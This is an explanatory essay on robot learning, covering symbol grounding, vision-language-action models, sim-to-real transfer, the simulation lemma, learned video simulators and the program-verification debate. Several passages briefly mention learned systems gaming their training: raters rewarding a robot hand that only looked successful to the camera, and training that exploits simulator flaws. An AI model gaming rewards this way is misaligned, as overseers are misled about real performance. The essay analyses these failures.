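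One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected soda cans from offices without a central plan. When its wheels stopped, its arm began to search. When something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, its hand closed, which made the arm draw back. If a person put a can between the fingers, Herbert carried on as if it had found the can itself.

Herbert kept no record of where cans were, so it could not act on an outdated one. But the beam would respond the same way to a candle, so the hand's success at closing on cans did not show that anything in the robot distinguished cans from candles. Herbert also produced no claims. A heating plant's operator may want to know how hot the water was last night, and a machine that responds only to what is in front of it can't provide that information.

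### Robots that name what they see

In a 2008 chapter, *The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?*, the AI researcher Luc Steels said he thought experiments with robots had solved the problem. In his experiments, two artificial agents look at the same coloured shapes through cameras. One picks a shape, finds a feature that distinguishes it from the others, and produces a word for that feature, inventing one if necessary. The other points to the shape that best fits its own use of the word. If it points to the wrong one, the first agent indicates the right one, and both adjust their links between words and features. After many rounds, groups of agents developed shared words and similar colour categories that nobody had programmed into them.

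Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi had already set a stricter standard in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). Under it, designers may not build in the meanings that a solution is supposed to explain, or supply them while the system learns. The system may have sensors, motors and ways of learning. They examined eight proposals, including Harnad's and an earlier version of the guessing game, and concluded that all of them broke this rule. For example, a network that learns "horse" from labelled photographs gets the category from whoever labelled them.

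Steels can reply that his agents formed their own colour categories and that the designers supplied only the game. He seems right about the categories, but the designers also decided what pointing meant and what counted as winning, so the agents did not start from nothing. Children don't either, since they have inborn tendencies and parents who correct them. Taddeo and Floridi's condition is reasonable if we want to know how meaning could first arise, but an engineer can test a robot that doesn't meet that condition.

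The guessing game has another limit, which matters more for testing: two agents can win while using the same word for different things. If all the red shapes in view are on the left, one agent can use a word for "red" and the other can use it for "left", and they will win every round. Only a scene with a red shape on the right would expose the difference.

### From camera images to movements

Most current work on general-purpose robots uses vision-language-action models, which start from networks trained on pictures and text. The American company Physical Intelligence makes the π series of these models. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one model in the series and the two-armed robot used to test it.

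The network receives images from three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. It also receives the positions of the joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first outputs a short text naming the next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup". A smaller part of the network then produces a sequence of joint positions, 50 for each second of movement. The motors move the arms, the cameras record the result, and the network uses the new images to produce the next sequence.

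To produce a sequence, this smaller part starts from random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form a plausible movement. This lets it produce one of several good movements. For example, an arm can go round a cup on the left or the right, but a network that output the average of the two paths would knock the cup over.

Each round of computation takes about 100 to 150 milliseconds on a powerful processor, so the arms carry out five to eight commands before a new image can affect them. But the images show the actual cup and table, so if the gripper closes beside the cup, the next image shows a closed gripper and a cup that hasn't moved. A model that had only read about cups wouldn't get this information.

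*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with about five billion parameters. The model also takes in earlier camera images and, if available, a picture of how the scene should look a few moments later. A separate world model generates that picture. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models work similarly. In version 1.5, released in September 2025, one model plans the steps and another turns them into movements.

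### Three sources of feedback

Developers usually begin with demonstrations. A person controls the robot's arms remotely, and the network learns to make the person's movements as probable as possible, given what the cameras recorded:

maximise the average of log π(movements | images, joint positions, instruction)

Learning from demonstrations is very close to learning to predict text. Training adjusts the network to match the recorded movements, whether or not they worked. The physical world affects training only because the demonstrators could see what they were doing.

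Physical Intelligence says that with demonstrations alone it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. To see why, suppose a task involves 200 decisions, and one wrong decision ruins it. The network can succeed half the time if it gets about one decision in 290 wrong, but to succeed 95 per cent of the time it can get only about one in 3,900 wrong. Real robots can sometimes recover from mistakes, but a network that has seen only smooth demonstrations has had little chance to learn how.

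People can also compare two attempts and choose the one they prefer, as they did with simulated robots in 2017. Researchers have since used direct preference optimisation to train vision-language-action models to pick up and place objects. By comparing attempts, raters can favour movements that are hard to describe in a rule. But they can also reward an attempt that only looks good, as they did with the robot hand that moved in front of the camera.

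A trained network can supply the preferences instead of people. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of a robot arm pushing blocks around a table. Its system outputs a movement for each step and a description of it, such as "move the green circle near to the green star". A separate network, trained on human descriptions, scores how well a text fits an image and a movement. The system generates several pairs of text and movement for the same scene, and training favours the text from the highest-scoring pair over the text from the lowest-scoring one. This can make a robot's descriptions of its movements more accurate, but only as far as the scoring network is reliable, and an accurate description doesn't make the movement useful.

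The remaining option is to train on whether the task succeeded. Amin and colleagues did this with π∗0.6, after first training it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot attempted a task many times, and people recorded whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an expert took over the controls to correct a mistake. A second network then learned to predict, from the images, how many time steps remained until success. This makes it possible to judge individual movements within a long attempt:

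advantage = predicted steps left before − predicted steps left after − steps taken

If the second network predicts 100 steps to go, and ten steps later it predicts 80, the movement gained ten steps. If it predicts 115, perhaps because an arm has crumpled the shirt it was folding, the movement lost 25. This gain or loss is the movement's advantage. During training, each movement comes with a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage is above a set threshold. When the robot is in use, the label is always "positive", so the network produces movements like the ones that led to quick progress. Amin and colleagues label all human corrections as positive, which assumes the expert was right.

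They repeated this process for two rounds on several tasks:

| Task | What counted as success | Training attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 300 | Over 90% success, with 50% more successes per hour |
| Assemble cardboard boxes | Built, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | 600 alone, 360 with corrections | About 90% for folding and for labelling, with twice as many successes per hour |
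| Fold one T-shirt to a strict standard | Collar centred and facing up, within 200 seconds | 600 | 97% success |

The robot also made double espressos with a success rate above 90 per cent, and in one run it made drinks for 13 hours. It did less well at folding many kinds of clothing, though training roughly halved its failures.

These are good results for tasks with cloth, cardboard and liquids, but Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) say in the conference version of *π∗0.6* that they tested each task in the same setting where the robot had practised it. People still judged every attempt, reset the scene and supplied corrections. Their judgements could be wrong, but they are much better evidence than a general impression of a video, because people judged the boxes and shirts against set criteria, such as whether the box was damaged and whether the stack was stable.

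If the account of content that Coelho Mollo and Millière defend is right, training on results could mean that a state that helps π∗0.6 fold boxes is about a box, not only about pictures of one.

### What success depends on

The strict T-shirt task shows how much a robot's learning depends on what counts as success. Under the ordinary standard, the shirt only had to be folded and on the stack, so an attempt could succeed with the collar facing down, even though the camera showed the collar. Before the extra training, the robot often failed the strict version, which also required the collar to face up. Once the people judging the attempts counted the collar, two rounds of practice nearly eliminated the error.

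Training a robot can select for an internal state that tracks temperature only if success at the task depends on temperature. Suppose a robot in a heating plant carries sample tubes from the tank to a bench and succeeds if the tube arrives without spilling. The movements are the same whether the water is at 62 °C or 80 °C, so thousands of successful trips would not select for such a state. If the task were to mix hot and cold water until a thermometer read 40 °C, success would depend on temperature, and training could select for tracking it.

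Task success is also weaker evidence about a robot's sentences than about its movements. In π∗0.6, the label "positive" or "negative" comes after the text that names the next step, so it affects the movements but not the text. Wulff and colleagues argue more generally that success rates for robots of this kind do not show whether the text a robot produces fits what it sees and does. A robot could output "pick up the red cup", pick up the blue one, and still complete its task if any cup would do.

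The best defence of robot bodies is that they can be given more tasks. A robot that only moves cups needs to track little more than their position and shape. If it also has to fill them, stack them and microwave them, its success will depend on how much they hold, how wide they are and whether they contain metal. Each new task can expose errors that earlier tasks did not. This favours Harnad's demanding test, since a robot that could do everything a person does would have far fewer such errors left. But somebody still has to choose the tasks and notice when the robot fails, so an error about a cup's metal rim will show up only if someone switches on the microwave.

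### Exploring without a task

A robot might avoid this dependence on tasks by exploring and learning to predict what happens. Fang (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, tested a small version of this idea. An agent moved at random for 100,000 steps without rewards or text. At each step, a network compressed the agent's view into 32 numbers and learned to predict the next 32 from the current ones and the action.

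Fang then fitted linear probes to these numbers. The probes identified which of four directions the agent was facing 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.7 per cent for a probe on an untrained network and 25 per cent for guessing. Fang also measured the correlation between how similar the network's states were and how close together the agent's positions were. It was 0.029 before training and 0.144 after. Training therefore organised the network's states by place and direction, but only weakly.

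The "physical" world in this experiment was MiniGrid, a simple computer simulation in which an agent moves from square to square. It has no friction, sensor faults or objects that bend. The experiment can therefore show that predicting the results of actions leads a network to encode some features of a simulated space, but not whether such learning carries over to real machines.

Fang's experiment also can't show that acting made the difference. Fang compared the trained network with an untrained one, but not with a network that saw the same images without being told which actions produced them. That missing comparison would test whether the agent's movements taught the network anything it would not have learned from the images alone.

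We can learn more about exploration from a failed trial. When the environment was four rooms joined by narrow doorways, the agent spent less than 3 per cent of its training steps outside the first room, and the probes never identified the agent's direction more than 30 per cent of the time. Acting at random gave the network plenty of data, but nearly all of it came from the first room. A robot that explores a heating plant without a purpose would probably not heat the tank to 90 °C, and might never open the valve that matters.

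### New appliances and new robots

π0.7 is a better test of whether what a robot learns in one place is useful in another. Its developers report that this single model matches the versions of π∗0.6 that they had trained separately for laundry, espresso and boxes. Its training data included failed and clumsy attempts, with notes on their speed, quality and mistakes, so that it could learn from them without copying them.

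According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 also folded T-shirts with 80 per cent success on an industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. Experienced operators controlling the same robot remotely did about as well on their first attempts. This transfer is hard because the new arms have different proportions, so copying the old joint positions would put the grippers in the wrong places.

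Its results were more mixed when the developers asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, an unfamiliar appliance. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports a success rate of 5 per cent without guidance and 95 per cent with detailed instructions from people. So the robot could make the movements, but without guidance it mostly could not work out which ones the task required. Exame adds that the model can't carry out a long task, such as making toast from start to finish, from a single command.

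It isn't clear how new the air fryer task was. The developers found only two training episodes in which one of their own robots closed an air fryer. But the data also included recordings from another laboratory's robot, and The Decoder points out that one shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. The developers say the episodes are quite different from their test, but accept that with so much data nobody can be certain which tasks are new. This makes it harder to predict how the robot will do in a kitchen that nobody has recorded.

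Outside checks would help, but Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu'ils n'ont jamais apprises* notes that no common method exists for them. Each team uses its own conditions and criteria for success. Most buyers will also probably still need to train the model on their own robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced what looks like a paid service for outside developers in October, describes customers uploading data and adapting the model to their own applications.

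### Can video teach touch?

Brooks is sceptical of the current approach too, though he has long argued that intelligence needs a body. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticised companies that hope to teach humanoid robots to use their hands mainly by showing them videos of people. A video doesn't record what the fingers feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people whose fingertips have been numbed find it much harder to pick up and strike a match, even though they can still see it. Brooks also argued that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already had good ways to record them, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch.

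His argument is about missing information, so more videos of the same kind would not answer it. A tight jar lid and a loose one can look the same, and a video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard they gripped it. The π∗0.6 robot received no input from touch sensors either.

But a robot's own attempts provide some of the information that videos lack. If the lid doesn't turn, the next image shows this. An arm that meets resistance may also stop short of its target position, and its joint sensors record the difference. The π∗0.6 robot could press ground coffee into a filter and fold cardboard with only cameras and joint positions, so touch sensors are not necessary for every delicate task. But the feedback can come too late, since a robot may drop a glass before an image shows that its grip was too weak.

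Supporters of scale can also cite some results. In posts from December 2025, Physical Intelligence said that robot models become able to learn from videos of people as they scale, and that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by fine-tuning its latest model. These are the company's own claims, and training a model for each difficult task doesn't show that it has general dexterity. The π∗0.6 robot also had simple two-jaw grippers, so its success doesn't test Brooks's claim about humanlike hands.

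Robot datasets are growing quickly. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a model from Xiaomi whose developers used more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot recordings, or about 11 years of continuous movement. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. An hour of video and an hour of reading are hard to compare, but by this rough measure robots have far less data to learn from.

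More data may not be enough. *GroundingPI* (2026) says that broad training does not necessarily give a model the precise perception that physical tasks need, and proposes teaching that perception before the robot learns to act. This could help a robot find the edge of a lid, but it would not show how tightly the lid was screwed on. Researchers could test Brooks's objection by giving the same robot the same number of attempts at opening jars with and without touch sensors.

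## Can what is learned in simulation be shown to hold in the physical world?

What a robot learns in simulation can carry over to the physical world, but only tests on the physical system can show that it has. Simulators are attractive because they are fast and nothing in them breaks. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how OpenAI trained a controller for a robot hand on computers that generated about two years of simulated experience every hour. The real hand often broke during testing, and each repair took time.

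### Where simulators go wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the physical system, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well the same policy does in each. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines the robot's next action from its sensor readings. A simulator can model friction quite inaccurately without causing a performance gap if the robot only has to push a box out of a doorway, but a much smaller error may cause one if the robot has to hold a wet glass.

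Contact is especially hard to simulate. When a rubber fingertip presses on a block, the rubber deforms, the friction depends on how fast the surfaces slide, and the block can alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators usually save computing time by treating both objects as rigid and touching at only a few points.

Motors and sensors cause errors too. A simulated motor typically delivers the requested force at once, whereas a real one responds late, has slack in its gears and weakens as the battery drains. Simulators often add random noise of a fixed size to each sensor reading, but real noise can vary with temperature, lighting and movement, and can persist from one reading to the next.

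A policy learned in simulation can fail in the physical world because of a sensor delay that the simulator leaves out. Suppose developers train a heating controller on a simulated tank whose thermometer responds immediately, and the controller learns to switch the heater off at 80 °C. The real thermometer lags by a minute, and the heater warms the water by 5 °C a minute, so the water is at 85 °C when the reading reaches 80 °C. More training in the same simulator would not correct this error, because the error never occurs there.

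Training can also exploit a simulator's errors. If simulated fingers can hold a block by a corner when the block would slip from real fingers, and this grip is the quickest way to earn reward, training will favour it.

### Measuring, randomising and correcting

Engineers can reduce the reality gap through system identification, which means measuring the physical system and adjusting the simulator to match. They send the same commands to the real and simulated robots, compare the movements, and adjust the simulator until the two match. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, found a fault in OpenAI's simulated hand this way. The two outer joints of each simulated finger moved by about the same amount, while the physical robot's fingers bent first at the joint nearer the palm. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce the physical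 fingers' motion.

If engineers can't tell what the simulator is missing, they can train a network on the differences between simulated and real movements to correct the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a study of fast drones in which a network supplied aerodynamic forces that the physics model had left out.

Another remedy is domain randomisation. Developers accept that the simulator will be wrong and train the policy in many versions of it, with different masses, friction and delays, so that the policy can't rely on any one set of values. They hope the physical system will fall within the range. This needs fewer measurements, but developers have to think of the right things to vary. Andrychowicz and colleagues' policy failed to turn a sphere more than a few times in a row, perhaps because they had not varied how objects roll.

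Developers can also continue training on the real robot. In *SERNF* (2026), a robot hand learned to rotate a cube in simulation, then practised on the real cube for seven 15-minute rounds. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a pen-spinning policy that needed fewer than 50 real examples after training in simulation.

### The robot hand

In OpenAI's 2018 experiment, a five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block to a target orientation without dropping it, then repeat this with new targets, up to 50 in total. The simulator treated all contact as rigid and turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls them with tendons. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore varied masses by up to 50 per cent and friction by up to 30 per cent in simulation, and added delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes.

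In simulation, the median trial reached all 50 targets. On the real hand the median was 13, and the ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. The researchers also trained policies without some of the variations:

| Simulator used for training | Median targets reached on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All variations | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical properties | 2 |
| No delays, slack or random pushes | 2 |
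| No variations | 0 |

The variations were expensive. Learning the task took about three years of simulated experience without them and about 100 years with them.

Memory also improved performance on the real hand, where policies without it had medians of only 3 and 3.5. A policy with memory can use its first few movements to infer the properties of the block and hand. After five seconds of simulated handling, the network's internal state was enough for researchers to predict with 80 per cent accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

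In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues used the hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves for the hand to carry out. The researchers automated the randomisation, starting with a single simulated environment and widening the ranges as the policy improved. A full solution of a well-scrambled cube took 43 successful steps. With sensors inside the cube to report its state, the best policy completed at least half the steps in six of ten trials and all 43 in two. With cameras alone, it completed half the steps in two trials and never solved the cube.

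Ten trials are too few to establish a precise success rate. With two full solutions out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3 to 56 per cent.

The experiment also showed that simulated results can mislead, because the vision network that did better in simulation did far worse on the real cube. Trained without randomisation, it misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, which is no better than guessing. A network trained with randomisation was off by 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

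Akkaya and colleagues also reran the 2018 block-turning policy. Its median in simulation was still 50, but its median on the real hand had fallen from 13 to 2. They suggest this was because both the hand and the simulator had changed since 2018. A successful transfer is evidence about one machine in a particular condition, so engineers may have to repeat the test after a repair.

### Recent transfers

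Some newer methods have a smaller gap between simulated and real performance. *DexSim2Real* (2026), a preprint, compares ways of training a robot to turn an object in its hand. With ordinary randomisation, the success rate was 65.3 per cent in simulation and 32.1 per cent in reality. With the preprint's method, in which a large pretrained model helps to set the simulator's parameters, the rates were 81.4 and 71.2 per cent. The method also uses several kinds of sensing, so better randomisation may not explain the whole improvement.

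A larger set of simulated demonstrations can train a robot better than a smaller set of real ones. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested a humanoid robot on three tasks that combine walking with handling objects. Policies trained on 100 real demonstrations per task succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 43.3 per cent for 100 simulated ones. With 800 simulated demonstrations, success rose to 66.7 per cent.

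But 800 simulated demonstrations don't guarantee a result like this. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), a policy trained on about that many per task averaged a 35 per cent success rate on a real robot arm. The two studies used different robots and tasks, so they don't show which method is better, but they do suggest that developers can't predict a robot's real success rate from the amount of simulated training.

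### How small errors add up

If we know how accurate a simulator is at each step, we can calculate how far a policy's real performance could differ from its simulated performance. Suppose the policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number below 1. The policy's value is the expected total of these weighted rewards. If γ is 0.99, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

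Suppose also that the rewards are the same in the simulator and the physical system, but the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any event. If ε is 0.01 and the block has a 5 per cent chance of slipping at the next step in the simulator, the real chance is between 4 and 6 per cent.

Let V(s) be the policy's value when it starts from state s in the physical system, and V̂(s) its value in the simulator. P and P̂ are the corresponding probabilities of moving to each next state s′ when the robot follows the policy. Each value is the immediate reward R(s) plus the weighted average value of the next state:

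V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V̂(s′)

Let D be the largest difference between the two values in any state. The first sum is an average of such differences, so it can't exceed D. In the second sum, V̂ always lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). At worst, the error moves a share ε of the probability from the best possible state to the worst, which changes the average by ε/(1−γ). Therefore:

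D ≤ γD + γε/(1−γ)

D ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

Researchers call this result the simulation lemma. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.001, the two values differ by at most 9.9 out of a maximum of 100. With ε at 0.01, they differ by at most 99, which guarantees almost nothing. 100 steps is also a short time for a robot. OpenAI's hand received about 12 commands a second, so it would take them in just over eight seconds.

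Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this bound is too pessimistic, because it keeps counting new errors after the simulated and real systems have already diverged completely. When the rewards agree, their bound is:

D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−ε))

This gives about 9.0 when ε is 0.001 and 49.7 when ε is 0.01. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because some systems reach it. In one example, a simulated pump always works and earns a reward of 1 at every step, while the real pump has a 1 per cent chance at each step of failing permanently. The policy's value is 100 in the simulator and about 50.3 in the plant.

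Developers usually pick the policy that does best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that this policy's real value can fall short of the best achievable value by up to twice the bound.

These guarantees depend on measuring ε on the physical system, because simulated trials contain no information about the simulator's own errors. If the simulator leaves out a fault that might occur once in 1,000 steps, engineers need about 3,000 real steps without the fault to be 95 per cent confident that it is rarer than that. The lemma requires a limit that holds in every state, so they would need to repeat this test for each state and action.

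Engineers can reduce the work by testing only the situations that the policy reaches. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the difference in value as a weighted sum of one-step errors, so errors in situations that never arise add nothing to it. But a new policy may reach new situations, and engineers would then have to measure the errors there.

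Total variation is also a very strict measure. If the simulator always moves a block to 30.0 mm and the real robot always moves it to 30.1 mm, the total variation is 1, its maximum, although the 0.1 mm difference is probably harmless. For most robots, the lemma is more useful for understanding how errors accumulate than for certifying a policy.

### What reliable success implies

By the simulation lemma, if a model is accurate, a policy's performance in it will carry over to the real environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a kind of converse in *General agents contain world models*: an agent that reliably reaches a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment that others can recover.

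The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. The probability of each outcome of an action doesn't change over time. The agent can observe the whole state and has at least two actions to choose from. The proof also assumes that the agent always takes the same action given the same goal and history, and that for every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

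To recover the model, the researchers offer the agent a choice between two goals that it can't both achieve. For example, a robot might have to bet on whether a sticky valve will open at least seven times in ten attempts or at most six. An agent that reliably succeeds has to choose the likelier outcome, so its choices reveal how likely the valve is to open. For each transition with true probability P, the estimate P̂ satisfies:

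|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

Suppose δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 100 sub-goals. For an event with a probability of 0.5, the estimate is off by at most 0.075. With 10,000 sub-goals, this maximum error falls to 0.0075. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the maximum error at 100 sub-goals is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. A very capable agent can therefore still misjudge the probability of a rare fault, which is the kind of error that made the simulated pump misleading.

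Richens and colleagues also show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the success of Brooks's can-collecting robot, Herbert, which had one simple task. In a small experiment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, although the models recovered from partly random agents are less accurate.

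The probabilities in the theorem are those of the environment in which the agent succeeds. If developers have measured its success only on a simulated tank, the recovered model describes the simulated tank, including any mistake about how quickly the thermometer responds. For the theorem to imply a model of the physical tank, the agent would have to succeed reliably at many goals there, which developers could establish only by testing it on that tank. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

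### Testing robots in generated video

Building a conventional simulator of a kitchen takes a lot of work, so some developers train a network to generate the video that a robot's cameras would record. The policy chooses an action based on each generated image, and the network then generates the next image. A person or another model then judges whether the robot in the video succeeded.

Google DeepMind tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. Rankings of the policies based on the generated videos were accurate, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Google DeepMind also compared one policy's predicted and real success after different changes to the scene, such as a new background or an unfamiliar object. The correlation was 0.86, but this figure isn't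 very precise because only four kinds of change were tested.

Other groups report even closer agreement. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.989 across eight policies in *RoboWorld* (2026) and 0.983 across six policies in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). The second test was easier because the network received the actions each policy had taken on the real robot, so it didn't have to generate images good enough for the policy to act on. In *PlayWorld* (2026), where policies did act on generated images, the correlation was 0.877.

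A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted success rates are correct. If three policies really succeed 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time and the simulator predicts 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the correlation is a perfect 1. Simulators can also overestimate success. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that several existing ones often did, and those in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were.

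Videos from learned simulators may also show the wrong kind of failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven learned simulators with reference trials, most of them run in conventional simulators and some on a real humanoid robot. In one example, the reference robot dropped a cloth, while the robot in the generated video tried to pick up the basket. A developer who saw only the video would try to fix the robot's choice of object rather than its grip.

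Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving the basket, that sharply reduced a policy's success. In one set of tasks, the learned simulators underestimated the drop in success in 95.2 per cent of cases. A policy could therefore look reliable in conditions where it would often fail. The test compared the learned simulators with a conventional one, so the result doesn't show how well they predict such drops in the physical world.

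Good agreement between simulated and physical results on familiar policies may not extend to new ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a learned simulator may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video. The risk is greater if developers also train the policy inside the simulator.

Learned simulators are more dependable for finding problems than for ruling them out. Google DeepMind's researchers used generated scenes to search for unsafe behaviour, then reproduced some of it on a real robot. A false alarm wastes a physical trial, but a failure that doesn't appear in simulation may go unnoticed until somebody is using the robot.

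Simulated trials can also reduce the number of real trials needed to measure a success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds 70 per cent of the time both in reality and in simulation, and the two outcomes differ in 10 per cent of matched trials. If engineers ran a very large number of simulated trials and used matched real trials to correct the result, they would need about half as many real trials as they would without the simulator. The saving depends on how often individual outcomes match, and there is none if they match no more often than chance. A correlation between policies' overall success rates doesn't show how often individual outcomes match.

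## What can formal proofs and tests establish about a physical system?

A formal proof can show that a physical system will behave as required if certain assumptions about it are true. Tests can provide evidence for those assumptions, but only in conditions like the ones tested. Computer scientists argued about this in the 1980s, when the US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on proving that programs were correct.

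### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar had detected its own signals reflecting off the rising moon, which its designers had not foreseen. Officials doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the station's software correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

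Such a proof compares a specification, which describes what the program should achieve, with the program itself, which gives the steps. It shows that any system that follows the steps will meet the specification. But designers write both in terms of a simplified model of the world. If the model includes missiles but not the moon, the program can meet its specification and the station will still raise a false alarm. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such proofs "relative consistency" proofs instead of correctness proofs. He said that logicians had a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world.

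A specification can also fail to express what its writers wanted. In Smith's example, a program receives a number C and must find two numbers whose product is C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification, but the writers wanted 2 and 7. If they rule out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith accepted that attempting a proof often exposes such slips, because it forces people to state their assumptions.

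The same limits apply to Lean, a proof checker for mathematics. A proof that Lean accepts establishes the theorem as stated, but people still have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant. If the statement describes an ideal tank, they also have to judge whether a real tank is close enough to the ideal one.

### Is program verification impossible?

The philosopher James Fetzer made the more sweeping claim in *Program verification* (1988) that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had written that one could in principle work out every consequence of running a program from its text alone. Fetzer replied that this holds only for algorithms, which are abstract. He argued that a running program is part of a physical machine, and that we can learn how physical machines behave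 only from experience.

*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter from ten researchers to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field claimed to offer an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare had claimed just that. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from relative verification, which applies to machines but is never conclusive. He also denied having said that verification was useless. The two sides disagreed less about what proofs can do than about what the field had promised. One of the ten, Nancy Leveson, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is close to Smith's view.

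Taken literally, the claim that program verification is impossible is false. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, points out that any real program provably meets a specification that is true whatever happens, though an engineer learns nothing from such a specification.

Engineers apply mathematics to physical things all the time. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise described three other researchers' argument that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. Barwise agreed that the difference is small for computers, because people understand the machines they have built. But he warned against confusing a model with the thing it models, which he called the "Fallacy of Identification". A theorem about a model applies to a machine only to the extent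 that the model fits the machine, and usually only experience can show that it does.

The computer scientist John McCarthy separated two kinds of specification in a draft reply to Fetzer, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). He imagined a program that controls airport landings. One specification covers only the program's inputs, outputs and stored data. For example, the program must not clear an aircraft to land until it has received a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is purely a mathematical question. The other specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on whether the sensors detect the aircraft, whether the pilots obey, and whether an aircraft outside the system is nearby. McCarthy thought one could prove that meeting the first specification leads to safe landings, but only within a theory of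 how pilots and aircraft behave.

Engineers still test programs that they have verified. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) reports asking a colleague what was left to test in seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers have verified every function. Testers still check code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, speed, and how the system works with other software. They also check that the verified functions do what people expected. Paulson says the evidence suggests that testers don't find bugs in verified code. He concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether.

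### What a proof adds for the tank

A proof about a heating controller shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Suppose the controller switches the heater off when the thermometer reads 80 °C, and the water must stay below 90 °C. Let r be the fastest rate at which the heater can warm the water, in degrees per minute, and L the longest delay, in minutes, before the thermometer shows the water's temperature. If the heater is on, the water was below 80 °C at most L minutes ago, and it can't have warmed by more than rL since then. So if the water starts below 80 °C and only the heater warms it:

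highest water temperature ≤ 80 + rL

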